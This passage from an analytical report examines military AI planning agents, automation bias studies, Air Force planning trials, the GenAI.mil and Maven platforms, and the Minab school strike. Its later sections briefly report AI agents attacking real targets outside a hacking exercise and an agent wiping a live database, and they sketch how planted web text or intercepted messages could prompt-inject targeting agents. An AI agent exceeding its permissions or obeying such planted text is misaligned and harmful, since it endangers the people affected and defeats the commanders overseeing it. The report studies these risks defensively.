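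The fixed menu of answers distorted some results. On arms-control questions, GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate about 70% of the time. Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample of prompts with "None of the above" added. The models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and each time they proposed cooperation with conditions, which the original menu had left out. A staff that asks an agent to choose between two plans could likewise leave out the one it would have proposed.

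Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human experts face the same choices, so their figures can't be used to judge whether people would have done better. Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in 2024, using a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. Payne reports that the models in that study were significantly more aggressive than the national-security experts and didn't properly account for differences between opponents. Jensen and colleagues write more cautiously that the models' responses could be more aggressive and changed with the scenario. Being more aggressive than experts isn't necessarily a mistake, since nobody knows how the crisis would have turned out, but it would give a commander good reason to ask what the agent had assumed.

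### What people do with the advice

Bad advice does harm only if someone follows it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn of CSET tested whether people do in a 2022 experiment on 9,000 adults from the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, and urban areas of China and Russia. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes that study and repeats its experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy.

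Participants had to identify aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of some pictures hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They were told whether it came from an AI system or a human analyst, and whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training.

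Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias followed a curve like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On that pattern, a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it too much, and more knowledge makes them more careful. A short introductory course could therefore do more harm than good. Very few participants were at the expert end of the curve, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the study's quiz questions about AI correctly.

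In the newer study, 236 cadets took the test in 2025. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people from the original sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. These rates include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

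Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but say they can't prove it. Skill at the task could also explain it. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians got 52%, which is hardly better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following a tested system, so some of what Kahn and colleagues count as bias was probably sensible. The adjusted figures account for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

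The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice, but this figure seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who kept it when the AI agreed. The advice was right in only about half the rounds, so rejecting correct advice in 45% of all rounds would mean rejecting nine out of ten correct recommendations. The number of rounds counted is also close to the total number of easier rounds with any AI advice. Kahn and colleagues note that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer, so the figure doesn't show that distrust of AI is a bigger problem than following wrong advice.

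Davidovic's conclusion depends partly on whether people question an agent less than they would a staff officer. This experiment suggests the difference may be small, at least for a simple visual task. The cadets changed their answers about as often on a human analyst's advice as on an AI system's. They switched nearly twice as often when the label said the adviser had been tested extensively. The young civilians made no significant distinction of either kind, although the full sample of 9,000 did respond to the labels. If officers behave like the cadets, the official description of an agent's testing will affect how much they trust it, so an exaggerated description would be dangerous.

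A planning agent writes a fluent argument with references, which gives an officer much more to assess than a one-line verdict on an aircraft. The officer can rarely check it against a picture in ten seconds. The experiment also measured only one form of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. It couldn't measure the other, failing to act because the system gave no warning. The officer in the earlier artillery plan example makes this second mistake, because the agent never mentions that a company might have moved into the wood.

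Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who has found no errors in a hundred drafts has little reason to read the next one closely.

The cadets will become officers, but they had not yet commanded anyone in a real crisis. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants and with mid-career and senior officers. Paul Lushenko published an experiment on AI and trust in the US military in 2025. Kahn and colleagues describe his work, including an earlier study of cadets, as showing that military participants trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how to use and supervise it. However, stated trust may not predict what people do at the end of a night shift.

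### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has run a series of trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the second, held in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, participants had to match a fixed supply of aircraft and weapons to a list of targets. In the third, participants had to produce broader plans that also accounted for fuel, risk, timing and routes.

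| Trial | Planners | Time | Plans judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 | Human staff | About 16 minutes for three plans | "On par" with the software |
| DASH-2 | Software | Under 10 seconds | 70% in one case |
| DASH-3 | Human staff | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| DASH-3 | Software | Under a minute | 97% for the best system |

Officials gave different impressions of DASH-2. Freedberg's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reported that Major General Robert Claude, who has no connection with the AI model of the same name, said the software worked about 400 times faster than people but not all its plans would work. He expected that humans would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future" (Breaking Defense, 2025). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported that the algorithms could still propose bad or nonsensical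 options.

The US Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* gives a more favorable account. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The higher figure is a forecast. The statements are compatible, because human planners also produce plans that don't work, but a reader of the article could easily miss that up to three plans in ten had failed.

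The US Air Force reported that in DASH-3 the best system's plans were 97% "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% for the human plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, said his team had seen no hallucinations. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests in which planning software had made subtle errors. A plan with no invented facts can still fail, for instance if it sends an aircraft further than its fuel allows.

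The comparison with people needs some care because the 97% is the best system's score, whereas the 48% describes human performance in general. If DASH-2's human planners matched software that got 70% right, either the third trial was harder or its judges were stricter, so the rise from 70% to 97% doesn't measure how much the software improved. The Air Force also evaluated its own trials and announced the figures as "initial results" in news articles, without the problems, plans and scores that outsiders would need to check them.

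The trials' organisers had relevant expertise. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* lists the Air Force's battle-management team, the research laboratory's human-performance wing and a combat training squadron among them. But the battle-management team is also responsible for bringing such software into service. The announcements refer to "AI", "machines" and "algorithms", so the systems may not have been language-model agents. A specialised program that calculates routes and fuel could do very well at this task and still be useless for reading intelligence reports.

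Faster planning saves time only if checking the plans doesn't use it up. In DASH-2, two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70% worked, about 90 per problem would fail. An officer who spent one minute on each plan would need five hours per problem to find them, so the software would have to select a few for the officer to see. The officer would then know only about those few, like the commander who chooses among three routes to the port without knowing about the other nine.

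The time savings are much more favorable with a single plan. If the software takes one minute and an officer spends ten minutes checking the result properly, the staff has a plan after 11 minutes instead of 19.

A more accurate system can also make up for some inattention. Suppose that 30% of a system's plans are bad and that a careful officer catches nine out of ten of those. Then 3% of all plans are bad and get past the officer. If the system produces only 3% bad plans, the same share gets through even if the officer checks nothing. A staff could therefore check less without letting more bad plans through, provided that the system remains 97% accurate outside the trial. An enemy who jams a sensor or changes tactics may well lower that accuracy, and by then the officers will have lost the habit of checking. The remaining bad plans may also be the hardest to spot.

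### Whose judgement decides

Even a perfect score in such trials wouldn't answer Davidovic's objection that when an agent merges and interprets the data, it leaves little for human judgement to explain. She compares the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person. Although the prosecutor made the final decision, the mistake came from the officer's choice of evidence.

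Davidovic limits her conclusion to agents that merge data or manage battles in lethal operations, and she doesn't require a person at every step. By this standard, the planning staff's agent can count trucks, but it becomes a problem when it describes a wood as clear and proposes shelling it.

People under pressure also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. The passengers would have lived if the crew had trusted the system. If the DASH-3 result holds up, trained people also make mistakes in routine work, since the plans they produced failed more often than not.

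This reply answers part of the objection. Davidovic notes that people insist on human judgement for several reasons, including safety, responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions. Of these, error rates bear mostly on safety. If careful trials showed that officers with agents killed fewer people by mistake than officers without them, it would be hard to justify excluding agents on safety grounds. A commander would still have to answer for the strikes that went wrong. Investigators could ask the crew of the Vincennes what they had seen and why they had fired. An agent can also produce an explanation, but it may not describe what actually led to the recommendation.

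Her comparison with a prosecutor also suggests a remedy, because many legal systems require the authorities to disclose evidence that helps the defence. A headquarters could likewise require its agent to keep every report it set aside, list those that conflict with its recommendation and let an officer open the originals. But the agent would have to interpret which reports conflict, and Davidovic doesn't want to leave that job to it. An officer with a day to plan a strike could search the originals independently, but one with only two minutes could not. This lack of time makes the agent riskier to rely on, but it also makes the officer more likely to make the kind of mistake the crew of the Vincennes made, which is a reason to use the agent.

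Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic. She recommends that armed forces stop treating a human signature as their main protection, test officers and agents together, and build in limits that don't depend on the language model's interpretation. In the planning staff's case, an ordinary line of code could block any proposal to fire on a place if the latest report of friendly positions there was more than an hour old. This check would have stopped the plan to shell the wood, regardless of the agent's draft or the officer's fatigue.

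## Deployed systems: usage, incidents and combat

GenAI.mil, a website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial language models, opened on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. A pop-up on staff computers announced it: "I want YOU to use AI". At least one senior Army official wondered whether hackers had put the pop-up there, according to Fortune (2026). Posters around the Pentagon and an email from Hegseth then confirmed that it was genuine, according to the website of Joint Base San Antonio, a military base in Texas.

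OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal, on 31 August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three are cleared for impact level 5, so staff may give them controlled unclassified information but not classified information. The planning staff could therefore use GenAI.mil to sort unclassified repair records, but not to read secret deployment plans. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, wrote in July that the platform already hosted models at level 6 and above. But in the same article Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says he is still looking at higher levels. Edwards may have confused GenAI.mil with separate agreements under which companies supply models to classified networks.

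### Users and agents on GenAI.mil

Officials have released user figures for GenAI.mil every month or two. The first large figure appeared in February in the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Later figures appear in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, a June announcement by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

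| Date in 2026 | Users | Agents built | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Over 1 million since launch | Not given | Department of War |
| April | 1.2 million since launch | 100,000 | DefenseScoop |
| 23 June | Over 1.6 million since launch | "Hundreds of thousands" | CDAO |
| Early July | Almost 1.7 million | More than 100,000 | Kelley; Edwards |
| September | Over 2 million in one week | Not given | Graham |

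Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said on 12 June that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI every day, up from 80,000 users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). This is very unlikely to be true of GenAI.mil. Eleven days later, the CDAO said that a little over 1.6 million people had ever used the platform, so about nine in ten of them would have had to use it daily. Michael was probably quoting the total for everyone who had ever used it. The September figure is more informative because it covers a single week, but someone who asked one question still counts the same as someone who works with a model all day.

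The agent counts are harder to interpret because the announcements don't define an agent or give the number still in use. Staff built the first 100,000 in about two weeks, according to Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense. ChatGPT's military version offers "custom GPTs", copies of the chatbot with saved instructions and files. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff could use the product for repetitive jobs such as filling in travel forms. A tool that fills in a form on request is closer to a chatbot than to the planning staff's agent, which looked up spare parts without being told to.

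Even simple agents need someone to keep track of them. An intelligence security official at the Pentagon told Defense One (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*) that following how each agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. Reviewing each of 100,000 agents for just one hour a year would take more than 50 full-time reviewers.

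Prompt injection is also possible on GenAI.mil. Its version of Gemini checks answers against stored Google search results, which is supposed to reduce invented facts but also means the model reads text from the open web by default. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members feared these results would corrupt the platform's data. An enemy could plant an instruction in a web page that a logistics officer's question would bring up. The damage would depend on what the officer had uploaded and whether the model could send anything out.

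### Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System is much closer to combat. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. The project first used AI to identify objects in drone video. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how the system is used to find and strike targets. An AI model searches live satellite and drone images and draws a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and an analyst checks the label. The user can then select the target and compare nearby weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. After ordering the strike, the user watches the result in the same program. Stanley said staff used to do this in eight or nine systems and moved each detection between them by hand.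 In 2024, the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

Palantir, Maven's supplier, claims that the system's user base has doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS estimates that Maven had roughly 80,000 users in May 2026, but it extrapolated this figure from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 using Palantir's growth rate. The Pentagon has committed to Maven for the long term. In March 2026, it decided to give the system its own budget line, and it then requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management platform for 2027.

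Much of Maven is an older kind of decision support that doesn't use agents. Palantir added language models through its AIP product, and so far these have been Anthropic's Claude models. One tool answers questions about uploaded documents, and another, Maven Agent Studio, lets staff build assistants with access to their organisation's data and tools. Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, said that language models could find patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. Palantir also lists deliberate planning with AI among Maven's basic functions, so the system overlaps with Thunderforge, the planning software Scale AI is building. It is less clear how commanders use these functions in practice. A 2023 Palantir video shows an analyst asking an assistant for options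 and then carrying out part of the plan, but the scenario was invented and the features were not yet available.

The only published accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats. According to those data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures give reason to doubt CSIS's claim that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

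Suppose the accuracy rates of 84% for analysts and 60% for Maven are the share of labels that are right, and that Maven labels ten times as many objects as a team of analysts. For every 100 objects the analysts label, they get 84 right and 16 wrong, while Maven labels 1,000 and gets 600 right and 400 wrong. Maven finds far more real targets, but someone has to weed out 25 times as many mistakes. The rates are at least two years old, and newer image models may do much better, but the Pentagon hasn't published an update that would show this.

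### Agents for targeting and cyber operations

The Pentagon announced in June 2026 that it had launched Agent Network, one of Hegseth's seven flagship projects. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners, and Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the technology. The department promises that commanders will make every decision and that testing will continue throughout development and use. The announcement is mostly in the future tense, so it doesn't show that any command relies on the agents yet.

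Unlike Maven's image models, Agent Network could be misled by text that an enemy writes. An agent that scans intelligence reports all day will read intercepted messages, and an enemy who knows that someone is listening could write one to mislead the agent as well as the analyst. Even if nothing can leave the network, a planted sentence could lead the agent to move a decoy to the top of the commander's list or remove a real missile launcher from it.

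Defense One reports a more basic objection to using agents for such work from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. A language model performs only a limited number of operations for each token, the word fragment it reads or writes. If a task needs more operations than the available tokens allow, the model can't do it properly and will produce something that only looks like an answer. An agent can avoid part of this problem by handing the calculation to an ordinary program, such as one that works out fuel and routes. But it still has to choose the right program and give it the right data, and if that choice is complex enough, the same limit applies.

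Uniformed commanders differ in how much they want AI to do. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa that troops had to be "very careful" about using AI in lethal operations, according to SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution*. He can imagine AI choosing targets one day, but only if people can be confident that it will strike where they intend. Others at his command talked mainly about using AI for administrative work. When reporters asked about Bradley's remarks, a Pentagon official said the department was concentrating on tools that would speed up strikes by finding targets faster.

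Army Cyber Command already uses AI agents in its work. It started Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for a few roles, such as data engineer, and has since tried to map out a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents, MeriTalk reports. Lieutenant General Eubank said that each group of agents has a daily check-in with a human team and that the command retrains agents when necessary. The next step, Project Griffin, would reduce that contact for agents that respond to intruders. The programme received more than 100 proposals, and in October the Army chose two companies for the part that takes action. A daily check would be too slow to stop such an agent from cutting off the wrong computer, so its safety depends mostly on the limits that operators set beforehand.

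### Allied systems

NATO allies also use Maven, according to CSIS. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) cites NATO officials at an air base in Sicily who acknowledged that member states apply different confidence thresholds and operational rules when using such systems. Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, imagines two allied teams receiving the same pictures. One fires as soon as the software makes a recommendation, while the other waits for a person to review it. The allies then fly duplicate surveillance and miss the best moment to strike. She wants allies to agree on what a given level of confidence permits, and to run exercises that give several units identical data to reveal differences in how they respond.

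Allied forces tested decision-support software in live-fire drills during Exercise Talisman Sabre in 2025. Kreps notes that exercises may make a system look more ready than it is, because nobody is jamming it. Ukraine, by contrast, uses its Delta system in combat. Delta combines drone, satellite and sensor data, and developers update it within days while units are fighting. Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems have recommended targets in Gaza at a scale that raised concerns about mistaken identity. It isn't publicly clear what data Gospel uses, so outsiders can't tell how often it is wrong.

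### What the claimed gains leave out

| Claimed gain | Tool | Who made the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A cyber task takes 15 hours instead of 100 | Agent for the 101st Airborne Division | Leader of the team that built it |
| An incident report takes 90 seconds instead of 20 minutes | Agent for World Cup security staff | The same officer |
| "Many tasks" take days instead of months | GenAI.mil | The Pentagon's AI office |
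| About 20 people match a cell of more than 2,000 | Maven, in exercises | CSET researchers |
| Targeting is 10 times faster with image models, and 5 times faster again with language models | Maven | An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency |

None of these figures comes with an error rate, although errors could easily cancel out the savings. The cyber agent saves 85 hours each time someone uses it. If a mistake takes 850 hours to fix, the agent saves time only if it causes fewer than one extra mistake in every ten uses. Missing an intruder could do far more harm than 850 hours of lost work. Captain Hetrick, whose team built the agent, may have good records of its mistakes, but MeriTalk's account of his talk gives only the hours saved.

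Maven has the best comparison in the table because it sets one targeting cell against another. CSET found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, matched the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell is widely considered the most efficient in American history. However, the corps was in an exercise, so it was not under fire and its targeting errors could not kill civilians. Twenty years of improvements in radios, drones and databases must also account for some of the difference. CSET has since proposed using similar tools to resupply ammunition and to shorten the 72-hour cycle for planning daily air missions, but it describes these gains only as possible.

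The other claims have no comparison group. Hetrick's team sat with the soldiers and studied how they worked, and a programmer who did the same without AI might have saved a good part of the 85 hours. Glassman told an audience that a shrunken team had used GenAI.mil to write a report to Congress in about a week. The team told him the report was their best in five years, but they were judging their own work, and he didn't name the report. He doubted that there would ever be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared measuring them to measuring what offices gained from replacing typewriters with word processors.

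He is right that nobody can add up every minute that two million people save. But the Pentagon could give one set of units an agent, make similar units wait three months, and have graders mark the work without knowing which units had the agent. The trial wouldn't delay adoption much, since the department can't train everyone at once.

### Secrets moving between networks

Agencies have good reason to keep quiet about data spills, so outsiders can learn more about the conditions that make spills possible than about how often they occur. A striking public example of these conditions comes from the war with Iran. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told a congressional committee in May that his troops had used AI "bots" to turn top secret intelligence into secret intelligence within seconds, SecurityWeek reports. Drone operators on the ground could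 then receive it.

This may well have saved lives, because a warning is useless if it arrives after the attack. But lowering a report's classification means removing whatever would reveal its source, and a language model can easily miss a clue that depends on other facts. It might delete the name of an intercepted caller but keep the exact time of the call, which is enough for the caller's own security service to find the telephone. If such a bot handled 500 reports a day and left a clue in one of every 1,000, it would cause a spill every two days on average, and the drone operators would have no reason to notice. It is unclear from SecurityWeek's report of Conley's testimony whether a person checked each report before it went out.

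Maven has a related function called Machine-Assisted Disclosure. It tracks what the United States may share with each ally and automatically sends approved material to partners' networks. A language model helps staff search the rules. CSIS notes that sharing intelligence with allies is notoriously slow, so this could be one of the most useful things AI does for a coalition. But a wrong answer about the rules could put a secret on another country's network, where the United States can't delete it.

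Other leaks start when staff use unapproved tools. Kreps describes "shadow" use, in which a unit adopts commercial software on its own, for instance to draft intelligence summaries. Such tools keep no record that a commander could inspect later. The cargo-ship scare in the spring may have involved shadow use, if the analyst's chatbot was commercial. Kreps recommends giving staff secure tools for common tasks so that they have less reason to use public ones. This is a strong argument for GenAI.mil, even if the platform saves no time.

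An approved program can become unsafe when its supplier adds AI to it. Brandon Dixon, a co-founder of the security company Ent, gave the example of a hospitality company whose personnel staff sent sensitive records through WhatsApp. The company had approved WhatsApp but not the Meta AI assistant later added to it, and the records were exposed through the assistant, according to MeriTalk. Dixon's company sells protection against such exposure, but military offices also run commercial software that suppliers update, and a security officer who approved a program last year may not know what it does today.

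### Agents that do more than their job

The best-documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions are still those AISI recorded in July 2026, when agents attacked real targets outside a hacking exercise. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models did this, supply the Pentagon. OpenAI's models run on GenAI.mil, and Anthropic's have run inside Maven.

The findings give an officer filling in a travel form little reason to worry. AISI's agents had hacking tools, open internet access and no filters, whereas ChatGPT's military version mainly offers chat, files and custom assistants. Army Cyber Command's agents are much more like the ones AISI tested. Some of the command's agents work on attacking networks, and filters that block hacking would stop them from doing their job. The findings therefore matter most for this command, which has few agents and supervises them closely,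 and least for the platform with two million users.

Ordinary agents with permission to change records fall between these extremes. Illia Pashkov, who founded the AI company SINT Labs, told Defense One about a firm whose agent wiped a live database. He is enthusiastic about agents and has seen them do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He thinks the danger comes from a confident agent with no log and no person who "owns the call". If one of GenAI.mil's 100,000 agents deleted a unit's maintenance records, the unit would need to know which agent had done it, who had built it and whether a backup existed. The security official's remarks suggest that the Pentagon couldn't always identify the agent or its builder.

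### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including 123 children. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council counted 157 dead, and Iranian state media reported 182. American officials told reporters in March that military investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) and The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026).

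The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what is known about the causes comes from anonymous officials. They agree that the central mistake was an outdated entry in the main American targeting database, which still listed the school as a military site. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Walls and separate entrances had divided the two by about 2017, and pictures from 2018 showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but stored the note in a system with no link to the targeting database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays these details from a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials.

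The New York Times reported that targeting staff had relied on satellite pictures about seven years old, which didn't show the school. But pictures of that age would date from around 2019, a year after commercial satellites had photographed the football field. Either the military's pictures were older than reported, or they were too poor to show the change, or someone misread them. In March, investigators didn't yet fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command.

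People had less time than usual to catch the mistake. President Trump had ordered an overwhelming air assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon had also cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. The UN mission went further in October and found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a war crime, though a conviction would require a higher standard of proof.

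American forces used Maven in the campaign, but its part in the strike is less certain. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven generated and prioritised targets, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI systems helped staff process vast quantities of information. The claims about the strike itself are allegations. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the claim that Maven recommended the school as a target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development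 platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency".

The last two allegations point to different failures. If staff relied on Maven to warn them and it didn't, they failed to act because no warning came, a kind of automation-bias error that Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment couldn't measure. In that case, adding a warning would help. If staff clicked past a warning, another one would make little difference, and the software would have to block the target until someone had looked at a new image. Both allegations could be true, since the platform with the alerts may not have been Maven, or one office may have ignored alerts that the next office never saw.

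Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is responsible for the data's quality. After the strike, the company built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These tools suggest that such a check was feasible and that nobody had made it a condition of using Maven in a war, though they don't show that the earlier version was defective.

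It is still unclear what Maven displayed about the school, how long anyone spent reviewing the target, or whether a language model handled it. Claude was reportedly in use through Maven during the war, but none of these accounts attributes the error to a language model or an agent. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that would be consistent with any of the three allegations.

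Staff working by hand from the same database would have found the same false entry, but they could not have worked through 1,000 targets in a day. CSIS calls that pace a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. A force that strikes ten times as many targets must cut its error rate by 90% to keep the number of mistaken strikes the same. At a hypothetical error rate of one in 200, a list of 100 targets would have about a 39% chance of containing a mistake, and a list of 1,000 would contain five on average. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, similarly argues that misunderstandings about AI in the Iran strikes obscure a deeper question, the rate at which armed forces are trading deliberation for speed.

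If Maven saved hours of gathering data, Central Command could also have spent that time looking at recent pictures of each site. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before such systems, staff spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. According to the officials, the command used the time it saved to strike more targets.

### Waiting for the inquiry

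Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the findings had been delayed since then by the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, Egypt Independent reports. The 2019 note makes that explanation plausible. By early July, the administration had neither released the findings nor directly accepted blame, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Members of Congress demanded the findings later that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

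In October, IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) reported another explanation for the delay, that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report back until after the November elections. On 22 November, after the elections, the Pentagon had still not stated the causes, according to 72news.ru (2026), a Russian news site relaying an article in The Atlantic. The same article describes a memo from 3 March in which Hegseth barred support for congressional visits to Central Command's region without his personal approval. Senator Chris Murphy asked to see the command's headquarters in Qatar and was refused.

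The published inquiry into the Patriot batteries that killed three friendly aircrew in 2003 found that operators had no way to question the system's output. That finding was specific enough that an army could act on it by changing the display, the training or the rules for firing. Published findings don't settle every argument. Kreps writes that the combat system on the USS Vincennes misidentified the Iranian airliner in 1988, whereas Kahn and colleagues write that the system identified the plane correctly and the crew rejected its identification. But both can cite an investigation that found the crew made errors under stress.

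For Minab, a record of what the software showed would be even more useful, because it could show whether staff missed a warning or never received one. Kreps proposes that every AI-assisted recommendation include the time, model version, confidence threshold and supporting evidence. With this record, investigators could have checked within days whether the picture of the school was seven years old and whether anyone had opened it. Other headquarters have continued to use Maven since February. If their staff also expect it to catch old intelligence, they need to know whether it gave a warning in the Minab case before they handle the next large list of targets.

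## How security authorisation and AI risk rules weigh speed against harm

The planning staff's agent needs an authorisation to operate before it can run on a military network. The authorising official who signs it is often a general or a civilian of similar rank. That official may have only a handful of staff and be responsible for hundreds of systems. The requirement comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), which makes the head of each government agency responsible for protecting its information. NIST wrote the steps that agencies follow to comply.

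*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a CSET study of the security authorisation process, argues that officials have good reason to hesitate before approving a system. They may be blamed if it leaks, but they have traditionally faced no penalty for leaving a useful system in their queue for a year, and the cost of meeting their demands comes out of someone else's budget.

### Authorising the planning staff's agent

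The planning staff must first find an official with authority over its agent. There is no public directory of these officials, and the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, for fields such as aircraft, logistics and finance. Because the agent reads maintenance, supply and deployment files, several officials could claim authority over it or decline to take it on. If it also reads raw intelligence, the staff needs a second authorisation from the intelligence agencies, which run their own process. Carroll describes programmes "shopping" for whichever official seems likely to ask for the least paperwork.

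The next step is to categorise the data, since its sensitivity determines the impact level and therefore the security requirements. People disagree about the level even for ordinary software. Controlled unclassified information can go on level 4 or the stricter level 5, depending on whether the system counts as a "national security system", and commanders tend to think that theirs does. The planning staff's deployment files are secret, so its agent belongs on level 6. But the agent also produces information, such as the list of the brigade's weak points, that may be more sensitive than any file it read, so the staff would have to categorise the agent's answers before anyone has asked for them.

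Then the staff selects controls, the safeguards that the system must have. NIST's catalogue contains more than 1,000, and several hundred apply to most military and intelligence systems. A program built for a government-approved platform can inherit over 80% of the controls it needs. If 400 controls apply to an agent and the platform covers 320, the other 80 concern the agent itself, including which files it may read and whose orders it may follow. Using an approved cloud service therefore settles few of the questions that matter most for an agent.

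Access controls are especially awkward because one agent works for many people, some with narrower rights than its own. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use the term "confused deputy" for an agent that such a user exploits. They want each agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and the system to check permissions at every request instead of once at start-up. If a clerk who can't open the deployment files asked the agent which trucks would be abroad in March, the system would have to check the clerk's rights as well as the agent's, because the agent is allowed to open those files.

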